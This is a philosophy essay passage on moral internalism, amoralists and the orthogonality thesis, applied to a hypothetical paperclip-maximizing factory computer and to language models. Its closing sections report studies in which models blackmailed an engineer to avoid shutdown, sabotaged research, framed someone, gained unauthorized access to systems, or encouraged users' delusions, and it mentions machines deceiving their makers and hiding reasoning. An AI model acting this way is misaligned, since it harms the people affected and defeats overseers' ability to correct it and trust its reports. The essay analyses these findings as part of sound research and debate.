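According to the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a staunch realist would probably insist that moral beliefs override other motives. Human weakness of will is evidence against this claim, though perhaps only as it applies to creatures like us. A realist who thinks the claim holds for perfectly rational agents would then have to show that the machine is perfectly rational.

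Conditional internalism makes the argument weaker still because, as Dung points out, a superintelligence might not meet the condition. If moral judgments motivate only psychologically normal people, it is hard to know whether they would motivate a machine, which has no human psychology. Communal internalism doesn't help the argument either, because it allows exceptions such as a single indifferent machine among billions of people who mostly care about right and wrong.

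Smith's version offers more hope, because a machine could be practically rational in his sense. If it believed that a fully informed and coherent version of itself would want it to spare the town, its rationality would tend to make it want that too. But this tendency isn't part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it, so a machine could plan very well for its current goals without bringing them into line with what it believes that version would want.

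### An internalist can accept the paperclip machine

In his main reply, which doesn't rely on weights or conditions, Dung grants for the sake of argument that moral judgment always motivates. He argues that an internalist can still accept that a superintelligence could say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. She can say that the machine isn't making a genuine moral judgment, just as she says of Ruth.

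This follows from the form of the internalist's claim. "Necessarily, whoever judges is motivated" is equivalent to "necessarily, whoever isn't motivated doesn't judge":

□(J → M) is equivalent to □(¬M → ¬J)

Internalism implies that a machine with no motivation to do what it calls right doesn't really judge it to be right. That gives us no reason to expect that the machine will be motivated. Similarly, vegetarians by definition don't eat meat, so a man who calls himself a vegetarian but orders a steak isn't one, but the definition doesn't make him any more likely to send the steak back.

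The argument therefore also fails at its third step. If judging that it ought to spare people includes being motivated to spare them, we can't infer from a superintelligence's answers to moral questions that it makes this judgment, even if those answers are better than any philosopher's. We would first have to find out whether it is motivated to spare people, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

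*Against Coercion* (2026) has the same problem. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is "a genuine moral agent", the AI will align itself with objective values whatever its designers want. If a genuine moral agent is one that acts on moral truths, the claim is true but doesn't tell us whether any AI will be one. The paper also says that an AI whose instructions conflicted with objective morality would be "morally obligated to disobey our demands". It may be, but it might not do what it is obligated to do, just as people often don't.

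Dung says the amoralist's failure to make moral judgments has nothing to do with her intelligence. This is plausible if moral judgments are attitudes such as disapproval, since high intelligence doesn't seem to guarantee disapproval of killing. The claim is less obviously right on McDowell's view, on which a kind person's sensitivity gives her knowledge. If a machine can't have this knowledge without caring, an indifferent machine doesn't know some truth, and one might object that a superintelligence would know it.

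Arbital describes a paperclip maximizer that can predict very accurately what people will say and think about right and wrong, and whose other predictions are just as good. We could decide that it doesn't "truly understand" rightness, or even refuse to call it intelligent. Neither decision would make it less dangerous, because it could still build rockets and deceive its makers.

### Bostrom's ways of keeping the thesis

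The Humean theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis, because if beliefs never motivate by themselves, learning moral truths can't give a machine a new final goal. But Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on the Humean theory, and he suggests several ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

A machine might have standing desires strong enough to override the motivation its moral beliefs give it, as in the example of the town. This reply is enough against ordinary internalism, but not against the view that moral motivation always overrides other desires.

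Or the machine might be extremely intelligent but lack the moral beliefs that would motivate it. The post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that this is unlikely, because more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, and if there are moral facts, that should include more true moral beliefs. This seems right as a general tendency. But a paperclip maximizer needs true beliefs about things like steel and what people will resist, and it could have these without any view about what is really wrong. It could know what people consider wrong, as an anthropologist knows a society's taboos, without making moral judgments of its own.

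Bostrom also suggests that a machine's architecture might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. A theory about what beliefs can do wouldn't apply to such a machine. But it is hard to imagine how the machine would keep track of the world without something like beliefs. This is probably the least persuasive of his suggestions, though his argument succeeds if any one of them is right.

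Bostrom's last suggestion is that a machine could be excellent at choosing means to its ends but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. It might then fail to act morally, even if any *fully rational* agent would understand the moral facts and anyone who understood them would act on them. Bostrom illustrates this with a man invented by Derek Parfit who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be very good at planning, and might schedule his painful operations for Tuesdays.

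All these replies defend only a claim about what is possible. Armstrong shows that anyone who denies even this claim must accept that, for some goal, no kind of training could produce an efficient agent with that goal, and a human society that spent a million years trying to build one would have to fail. That is very hard to believe about a goal like making paperclips. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* accepts that its argument doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis, and concludes that superintelligent agents are *likely* to be moral.

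### Several claims called internalism

Writers on AI sometimes argue for or against "internalism" with a different claim in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, argues that we can't rescue the internalist intuition, by which he means the intuition that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone who isn't making a clear mistake. A paperclip maximizer can follow our moral arguments, make no mistake, and still keep making paperclips. If an argument had to persuade everyone to be valid, no moral argument would be valid, so Yudkowsky thinks it is better to drop the requirement.

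Yudkowsky supports this in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* with a point about physical systems. If a transistor in a machine puts out +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument, engineers could build a nearly identical machine in which something resets the transistor to −3 volts at that moment, so that the machine rejects the argument. He writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments", since whether an argument is convincing depends partly on the mind that hears it.

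This seems correct, but it applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, since engineers could also build a machine that rejects a proof about prime numbers. Such a machine would probably be worse at engineering or codebreaking. The transistor argument doesn't show whether a machine unmoved by moral arguments would be worse at anything besides morality, which is the important question.

The argument also doesn't refute motivational internalism. Yudkowsky rejects the view that a valid argument must move every mind that understands it. Motivational internalism holds only that whoever makes a moral judgment is moved by it, so it doesn't require every mind to make one. An internalist could even welcome Yudkowsky's description of the paperclip maximizer, which doesn't disagree with us about what is right because it asks only which plan leads to the most paperclips.

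Arbital recognizes the difference and calls the target "universalist moral internalism". But its summary of what most philosophers mean also differs slightly from motivational internalism, which says that someone who calls an act right is motivated to do it. On Arbital's summary, she is claiming, among other things, that the act motivates her, and she could be wrong about that, as people often are about their motives.

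Another confusion is between motivation and reasons. Dung first defines internalism as the view that whoever judges that she ought to do something "has a reason or is motivated" to do it, which combines two theses. An amoralist needn't be a counterexample to this definition, because someone who judges that she ought to spare a town could have a reason to spare it without being motivated to. Dung then sets reasons aside and discusses only motivation, which is what his argument depends on.

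The half of the definition about reasons is doubtful in any case. If a man becomes convinced that he ought to burn down a library, it doesn't follow that he has a reason to do so. Perhaps the definition appeals to people because they are thinking of moral rationalism, which says that a person has a reason to do what she really ought to do. The man has no duty to burn down the library, so moral rationalism doesn't imply that he has a reason to.

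Klocksiem argues that moral rationalism doesn't support motivational internalism, though many philosophers have thought it does. He distinguishes *motivating* reasons, which help to explain why someone acted, from *justifying* reasons, which help to show that the act was justified, whether or not they moved anyone.

Internalists hold that moral judgments motivate people, whether or not those judgments are true. If moral facts themselves gave people motivating reasons, a woman who ought to report a colleague would be moved to do so even if misleading evidence had convinced her that reporting him would be wrong. That is implausible, and internalists would expect her mistaken judgment to move her to keep quiet. Restricting the claim about moral facts to cases where she knows what she ought to do would leave out false judgments, which internalism covers.

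Moral rationalism is more plausible as a claim about justifying reasons, but such reasons have no necessary connection with motivation. Klocksiem gives the example of a baseball coach who knows of research showing that patient hitting and home runs win more games. She prefers stolen bases and sacrifice bunts because she thinks that is how people should play, and she would rather lose that way than win the other way. She understands why the research might justify a different strategy, but she isn't motivated to adopt it.

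A superintelligence could be like the coach. Even if the suffering of the people in the town gives it an excellent reason to leave them alone, we can't infer that it will.

The various claims have quite different implications for a machine that knows everything people say about killing, is not moved at all, and kills.

| Claim | What it implies about the machine |
|---|---|
| Motivational internalism | It doesn't judge that killing is wrong |
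| Conditional internalism | It doesn't judge that killing is wrong, or it fails the condition |
| Communal internalism | It may judge that killing is wrong, if such judgments motivate others in its community |
| Universalist internalism | It hasn't understood the case against killing, or the case isn't valid |
| Reasons internalism | It has no reason to stop, unless stopping would serve something it already cares about |
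| Moral rationalism | If it has a duty to stop, it has a reason to stop |

Someone who substitutes one of these claims for another can reach almost any conclusion. Reasons internalism and moral rationalism together could imply that the machine did nothing wrong, as they could for Ines, which is nearly the opposite of what people hope "internalism" will show.

### Whether a rational machine would give up paperclips

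The best case against the orthogonality thesis doesn't need motivational internalism. The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* starts from Parfit's man but draws the opposite conclusion to Bostrom. It argues that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and he would start to care about his pain on Tuesdays. Likewise, a machine vastly more intelligent than any human would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and if it were really rational, it would change its goal.

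The post answers several objections. We can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, but we can also imagine a brilliant creationist, and we still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. Skill at choosing means is only one part of reasoning, and a machine that could take over the world would probably be good at the other parts too. It would have to know mathematics, so why not ethics? Humans evolved to reproduce, yet we have reasoned our way past some of our evolved instincts.

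These are good reasons to think that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning. But the post makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that a fully rational agent would pursue what is worth pursuing. The second is a prediction that a superintelligence we built would do so. The second follows from the first only if the superintelligence would be fully rational in the relevant sense.

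If full rationality includes wanting what is worth wanting, the first claim is easy to accept, but a machine's skill at physics and strategy is poor evidence that it is fully rational. If "rational" just means good at reasoning, the machine probably would be rational, but the first claim becomes controversial. Parfit's man, for example, might agree that his attitude to Tuesdays is arbitrary and still not care about next Tuesday. The post replies to a similar worry about intelligent psychopaths by saying that most people suffer from weakness of will, while fully rational AIs wouldn't, but this again assumes that the AI is fully rational.

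The comparison with creationism is also weaker than it looks. A machine that shared a creationist's false belief about fossils would make worse predictions about what it will find in the ground, but wanting paperclips isn't a belief and doesn't lead to false predictions. The comparison with evolution is better, because people do revise what they care about. But when someone reasons her way out of disgust at a harmless stranger, she may be relying on sympathy or a wish to be fair that she already had, and a machine might have nothing comparable to rely on.

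Häggström describes another possibility, in which a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to care about preserving ecosystems. It compares the goals by its present standard, which is how many paperclips will result. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it doesn't switch. On this account the machine can think about its goals, and may even argue well for preserving ecosystems. Dung's summary of his paper makes the same point with a football player, who would hurt her team's chances if she started wanting the other team to win.

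But Häggström concedes that this reasoning is slightly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal that governs all its reflection, which someone who accepts the Tall Order would deny. The argument shows that the paperclip machine is a coherent idea, but whether real machines would work that way depends on how people build them.

Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers define. Designers can train a system to be very good at maximizing many different rewards, including silly ones. Some video-game systems have learned to go in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as the designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce a machine that can handle most real-world tasks. If only certain kinds of reward could, high intelligence might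 place some limits on a machine's goals.

Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that a machine's goal may move through the space of all possible goals as the machine reflects, and settle somewhere. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is right, it always settles at the goal that morality prescribes. There may also be a moderate number of stable goals, some good for us and some terrible, in which case designers would have to start the machine close enough to a good one.

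Uncertainty about these questions should make people somewhat less worried. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives the thesis a probability of about 50%, and suggests that someone who was 99% sure that AI would kill everyone should therefore go down to about 50%. That drop is justified only if we are safe whenever the thesis is false. We might not be, even with a machine that always did what was right. Häggström notes that if only pleasure mattered morally, such a machine would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* accepts this possibility and says that if killing us were for the best, we shouldn't try to prevent it.

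## Whether an artificial optimizer is an amoralist

An artificial optimizer is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a given final goal. If its goal has nothing to do with morality but it can tell right from wrong, it looks like a purer amoralist than Ruth or Ines.

Suppose a factory computer has to choose one of three plans for making paperclips. Its planner predicts how many paperclips each plan will produce, and its moral model accurately scores each plan for rightness from 0 to 100. Inspectors tend to punish what is wrong, so the planner also uses the scores to predict fines. The factory loses 1,000 paperclips in fines for every point below 100. The computer picks the plan that leaves the factory with the most paperclips.

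| Plan | Paperclips before fines | Rightness | Lost to fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump waste acid in the river | 1,000,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 910,000 |
| Treat the acid, but lock the fire exits to prevent theft | 930,000 | 40 | 60,000 | 870,000 |
| Treat the acid and leave the exits open | 850,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 845,000 |

The computer dumps the acid, although its moral model ranks that plan last. If the fines double, the totals become 820,000, 810,000 and 840,000, and it picks the most ethical plan. Someone who saw only this second choice might think the computer had a conscience. But if the government abolishes the fines, the computer goes back to dumping acid.

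This computer gives no weight to avoiding wrong acts, unlike the machine that demolished a town for its steel, which gave it a small weight. Suppose there are no fines and two plans would each produce 900,000 paperclips, but one has a rightness score of 10 and the other has 95. The computer picks whichever plan comes first on its list, as Ines might toss a coin to choose between her two buttons.

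### What each position says about the machine

Human examples of amoralists are hard to interpret because the depressed woman may still be faintly motivated and EVR had trouble deciding anything. The paperclip computer doesn't despair or give in to temptation, and an engineer can read its program and see that rightness affects its choices only through fines. It clearly has no moral motivation, so whether it is an amoralist depends on whether giving the acid plan a score of 10 amounts to judging that the plan is wrong.

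An externalist like Brink can say that the machine makes moral judgments, provided that it has beliefs at all. To support this, he could imagine changing one line of the program so that the machine picks the plan with the highest rightness score. It would then treat the acid and leave the exits open, but its moral model would be the same. If the score is a moral judgment in the changed machine, it seems odd to deny that the same score, computed in the same way, was one in the original.

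A noncognitivist can answer that the score isn't a moral judgment in either machine. On this view, the reformed machine's judgment consists of the score together with the rule that acts on it, and the original machine makes no moral judgment because it has only the score. The answer is coherent but relies on noncognitivism, just as the internalist's answer about Ines relies on internalism.

Tresan's communal internalism allows the original machine to have moral beliefs if it belongs to a community whose moral beliefs motivate people. But it isn't obvious that a factory computer belongs to any community.

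Smith could call the machine irrational because it doesn't adjust its goal to match its moral model's output. But EVR's irrationality showed in how he ran his own life, whereas the machine makes as many paperclips as it can, so calling it irrational wouldn't help anyone predict a mistake in its planning.

Someone who follows McDowell might reject the example on the grounds that recognizing cruelty requires a sensitivity that consists partly in caring, so an indifferent machine couldn't score new cases accurately. But the moral model might score them accurately by predicting what a kind person would say. The machine would then depend on other people's sensitivity, and its scores would be reports of their judgments.

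### Quoting people and going beyond them

R. M. Hare said that amoralists use moral words to allude to other people's value judgments. If engineers trained the moral model to predict what people condemn, this describes its scores very well, since a score of 10 means only that people would strongly condemn the plan. Hare's description fits the machine better than it fits Ines, who used to condemn things herself.

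A machine that cares only about paperclips would also have a reason to prefer a model that tracks public opinion to an accurate moral model. Suppose the acid in its plan would kill only snails, and nobody would mind. If killing the snails is wrong anyway, an accurate moral model would give the plan a low score and wrongly predict a fine. A machine that could improve itself would therefore replace that model with the one that tracks public opinion.

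Engineers could still build in a model designed to find moral truths and prevent the machine from removing that model. Suppose the model produces a new argument that killing snails is seriously wrong, and philosophers who disagreed study the argument and find that it is correct. The model can't be quoting anyone, since nobody held this view before. A defender of Hare might say that the model is working out what people's own principles imply. But to do that, it may have to correct those principles by reasoning about what is wrong, as Ines does when she revises her old views.

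The machine is easier for an internalist to dismiss than Ines, because it has never cared about right and wrong and so fits Smith's comparison with a woman blind from birth better than she does. But externalists can be certain that the machine has no faint motive to do what is right, and they could never be certain of that with Ines.

### Whether the machine judges anything

A smoke detector responds reliably to smoke without having any beliefs about fire. The moral model may likewise have no beliefs or judgments, only numbers that match how right each plan is. If so, the paperclip computer would lack the moral judgment that an amoralist is supposed to have, and its existence would be compatible with even the simplest form of internalism.

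Arbital describes two ways to think about a paperclip maximizer. One is that it ranks outcomes by number of paperclips, as we rank them by value, and so has something like a rival set of values. The other is that it deals only with questions of fact, such as which plan would produce the most paperclips, and never considers what ought to happen. Arbital presents the second description as the deeper one. That description also fits the factory computer, even though the computer has a moral model, because its planner uses the rightness scores only to answer a factual question about fines.

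It would help to have some test of when a machine has moral views of its own. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI has its own ethics, as opposed to its designers', when it has three capacities that work together:

- Moral reasoning: it can work out for itself which moral principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that someone gives it.
- Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right and avoid what is wrong, according to principles it has worked out.
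- Moral reflection: it can examine its own moral framework and revise it when it finds inconsistencies.

A machine with a truth-seeking moral model might have the first and third of these capacities, but it plainly lacks moral intentionality. By Lu's test, it would have no ethics of its own, however good its moral arguments became, and neither would Ines at fifty. But Lu offers the test to identify new questions in metaethics and doesn't claim that it captures our ordinary concept of morality. An externalist can therefore accept the test and still say that Ines, and perhaps the machine, makes moral judgments.

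Lu supports the test by comparing two game-playing machines. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers credited its enormous searches and its human-written rules for evaluating positions. Few thought it had any insight into chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat top Go players and developed strategies that professionals then studied and adopted. Lu thinks it is hard to deny that AlphaGo had some understanding of Go, whether or not it was conscious. Similarly, if an AI developed new moral principles and people learned from them, the best explanation might be that it had moral capacities of its own.

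This comparison also helps the externalist. Suppose someone connected AlphaGo to a program that always played the move AlphaGo rated worst. The combined system would lose every game, but AlphaGo would understand Go as well as before. If understanding Go doesn't depend on using that understanding to win, it isn't clear why moral understanding should depend on using it to do right.

Lu denies that current language models can reason morally, partly because they produce moral statements by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). That reason is hard to reconcile with Lu's own view that we should judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. If a model derived a sound moral principle that nobody had taught it, doing so one token at a time wouldn't show that it hadn't reasoned.

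### Armstrong's argument that capable optimizers can exist

A factory computer is no threat to anyone beyond its own river. It is a further question whether something very intelligent could have such a simple goal. Armstrong argues that it could, without taking a position on moral realism:

1. If we can measure how well an agent achieves a goal, we can turn the goal into a reward signal.
2. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is about as good as any agent could be at maximizing whatever reward it receives. But no computer could run it.
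3. We can still imagine an agent with AIXI's abilities that wants paperclips and has to design an agent that could exist in our world and pursue the same goal.
4. It would design the most effective one possible, and this would be a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer that could exist in our world.

The last step isn't fully secure. The ideal designer would find the best possible paperclip maximizer, but even that one might not be very capable. If pursuing paperclips somehow crippled every physical mind, no designer could prevent that.

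Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because it implies that even a rich, highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal. People can organize themselves to pursue almost anything if the pay is good enough, and nobody would expect making paperclips to make them worse engineers. Still, they would usually want the paperclips only for the pay, and many would refuse to demolish a town for them. The example shows that a group can be very good at serving a goal, but it is weaker evidence about minds that have no other goal.

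Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved that *we* could build a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal, so his warning to designers is modest. A cruise missile explodes even if people will die, and making it much smarter wouldn't by itself guarantee that it would hold back to spare them.

The argument doesn't show that the paperclip maximizer is an amoralist. Armstrong's agent might be extremely intelligent and indifferent to right and wrong, but whether it makes moral judgments is a separate question, which he doesn't need to answer.

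### Whether learning about the world teaches a machine to care

The factory computer's moral model is a separate part. If engineers removed it, the planner would get worse only at predicting fines. The philosopher Peter Railton doubts that highly intelligent machines would be like this. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations. If so, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its general intelligence.

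Railton begins with how children learn. Infants have to predict the people around them, so they build models of what others want and believe. By nine months they can recognize other people's goals from their behaviour. By three or four, they question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from someone in authority. Railton thinks they learn this largely through the same general abilities they use to understand the physical and social world.

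Railton finds some support in his students' answers to new trolley problems. In one, you can save five workers by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and die. In the other, you can wave five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step onto it and die. Both gestures kill one person and save five, yet 60–70% of the students say you shouldn't beckon, and 70–90% say you should wave. Most say they would trust a roommate less for beckoning but not for waving. Railton suggests that they are imagining what kind of person would do each thing, using the models they rely on to predict people in everyday life.

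These are classroom polls, but they fit the idea that moral judgment draws on general social understanding. They don't show that social understanding makes anyone care. Railton himself says that an artificial system could simulate other people's states of mind without sharing their feelings, if it could model those states and give other people's goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. The factory computer can model those states, but it gives other people's goals no weight.

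Like Montello, Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have rational deficits, including trouble foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves. If a lack of moral sensitivity always brought such problems, a paperclip maximizer would be a poor planner. But Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and succeed by taking advantage of others. He answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building one. No known human society consists mostly of people who play trust games in the purely self-interested way that economists call rational.

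This is a good reason to think that human science depends on trust. However, a paperclip maximizer could learn from the science people have already produced. It could also make a thousand copies of itself, which would share their data freely without needing any moral commitment to one another, because they would all want the same paperclips.

Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that people are more valuable as partners than as servants or raw material. That might well be true for a time. But this reasoning resembles Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements, and it fails when the machine no longer needs us, as Ines no longer needs Marta once she has her dam.

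Dung replies to Railton that the orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence and goals, not intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and still have no goal except making paperclips. This is a good answer if Railton has shown only that intelligence and moral *understanding* develop together. But Railton's idea of moral sensitivity includes responding appropriately, and if that were also inseparable from intelligence, Dung's distinction wouldn't answer him. Railton presents this as a hypothesis, and his evidence about responding comes almost entirely from human beings.

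### Whether general intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Another objection is that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to question its goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that machines will escape human control, they mean general intelligence like ours, only greater. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at achieving a given end. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but the two together don't show that superintelligence threatens humanity.

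Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. To be dangerous, it must be able to think about more than the game. It might realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. But supposedly it can't think that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon say this line between possible and impossible thoughts looks arbitrary. A human player can decide to let a child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up.

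The line would be arbitrary, as they say, but the machine doesn't need it. The factory computer's moral model could include every thought on their list, with a high score for honourable play and a very low one for stabbing people. It could even include the conclusion that paperclips are a worthless goal. The planner would use this conclusion to predict fines and still choose actions by how many paperclips they produce. Dung replies, much as Häggström does, that such a machine would have no motive to change its goal.

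Müller and Cannon ask whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could exist without motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. In the last two questions, they seem to confuse having no moral motivation with having no motivation at all. The factory computer is motivated to make paperclips, in whatever sense a machine can be, and that motivation makes it dangerous to people downstream. The first question is the old one about amoralists, and the computer will dump the acid whatever the answer is.

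People sometimes change their deepest goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. One is that its final goal could be like our drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't entirely convincing, since a hunger striker still feels hungry but acts on something she cares about more. The other is that the process that gives a machine its goals may be separate from its reasoning, even if the two aren't separate in people. The factory computer's designers built it that way.

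*Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs with sociopaths and serial killers. It says that lecturing such people on ethics does no good if neither morality nor empathy motivates them. It adds that people who learn about evolution don't usually feel moved to donate to every sperm or egg bank they can. We can understand the process that made us without adopting its "aims", and an AI could likewise understand its makers' morality without adopting it.

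The comparison with a sociopath works well for the paperclip computer, except that a sociopath has a human mind and may feel a little remorse. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply it to existing AI. They say that ChatGPT seems to know that psychotic people should take their medication and sleep regularly, yet it has encouraged such people's delusions and talked them out of their medication. This shows a gap between what the system can say and what it does. But ChatGPT may have failed to recognize that a particular user was psychotic, or learned to agree with users too readily, and neither would make it indifferent to right and wrong in general.

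### Language models and their own moral verdicts

Language models are much harder to compare with amoralists than the factory computer is, because the same network produces both their moral verdicts and their actions. Developers train this large network on text and then on examples and rewards. They don't write a rule telling it to choose by paperclips or any other criterion, so an engineer has no selection rule to read and no separate moral model to remove. To find out whether a language model acts on its verdicts, researchers have to compare those verdicts with its actions.

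Most research on the moral abilities of language models hasn't made this comparison. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that pointed out the morally important features. The papers also concentrated on whether models reached the right verdict. A psychopath who knew what people condemn could do well on such tests.

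*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, on acts that most people condemn even though they harm nobody. The models judged these acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently, and their verdicts, like people's, depended more on how bothersome an act seemed than on how harmful it seemed. In a second study, where GPT-5 could act as well as answer questions, it consistently condemned the acts but often helped with them when directly asked. It always refused when a request showed clear malicious intent.

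This looks like judgment without motivation, but there are other explanations. Someone can think it is wrong to eat a dead pet and also think she shouldn't stop others from doing it. Kennett and Fine's objection about EVR applies here too, since condemning the act isn't the same as judging that one ought not to help. GPT-5 may also have had some tendency to refuse, but its training to be helpful outweighed it. Its refusals in the malicious case show that it wasn't indifferent to every moral consideration, at least in its behaviour. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

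An experiment at Anthropic is evidence of a closer connection between verdicts and actions. Earlier tests had put models in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

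| Training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the new training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations giving users ethical advice | About the same as the row above |

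The advice conversations are the most interesting for the debate about amoralists. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI helped them think about it, but the AI faced no dilemma itself and took no action. Training on this advice still changed what the model did when it was tempted itself, and it took only about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, the rate was 19%.

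The same training wouldn't have this effect on the factory computer. It might improve the computer's moral model, but the planner would only get better at predicting fines. Claude's ability to say what someone else should do wasn't isolated from its own conduct. An internalist may find this encouraging, but it doesn't show that moral judgments necessarily motivate. The training might have changed Claude's verdicts and its behaviour separately, just as a photograph of a starving child gave Ruth's brother both a belief and a motive. Or it might have given Claude something like Svavarsdóttir's desire to be moral.

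What the models wrote before acting also makes them look unlike Ruth. A model that chose blackmail called it "an ethical gray area" but argued that its main directive mattered more. Ruth wouldn't bother to call the act a gray area, because she doesn't care that it's wrong. After the advice training, the model described blackmail as manipulative and unethical and decided to accept being shut down. These explanations may not reveal what produced the choice, though. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes what they write a less reliable guide.

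It can also be unclear whose verdict a model is giving. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a different name. They suggest that, under the other name, the model acted less like the character it had learned to be and more like the AIs in science fiction. The factory computer, by contrast, would have the same goal under any name. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This resembles Hare's distinction between reporting a standard and accepting it, except that here the standard belongs to the character the model is supposed to be.

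Other attempts to change how models behave have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The bad examples made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, whether the examples were good or bad made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The two teams used different models and documents, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

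Even at Anthropic, the advice experiment doesn't seem to be typical. Lindsey, who works on its interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, when Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on situations like those in the test, the models did well on the test but showed no similar improvement in broader checks. If a woman were honest only in situations like those her parents had warned her about, we might doubt that she cared much about honesty, but we wouldn't call her an amoralist.

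Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models running without their usual safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic partly blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One would expect the factory computer to be willing to do harm, but not to engage in motivated reasoning, because a machine that gives no weight to rightness has no need to persuade itself that its actions are acceptable.

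A better test for amoralism would resemble the story about Anna and the two phones. Researchers could ask a model which of two equally quick and effective ways of doing a task is wrong, then give it the task in a separate session, without mentioning ethics, and see which way it picks. If it picked the wrong one about half the time, across many kinds of task, it would be acting like the factory computer when no fines apply. If it usually avoided the wrong one, it would have at least the faint tendency that simple internalism requires, though philosophers could still disagree about whether it had judged anything to be wrong.
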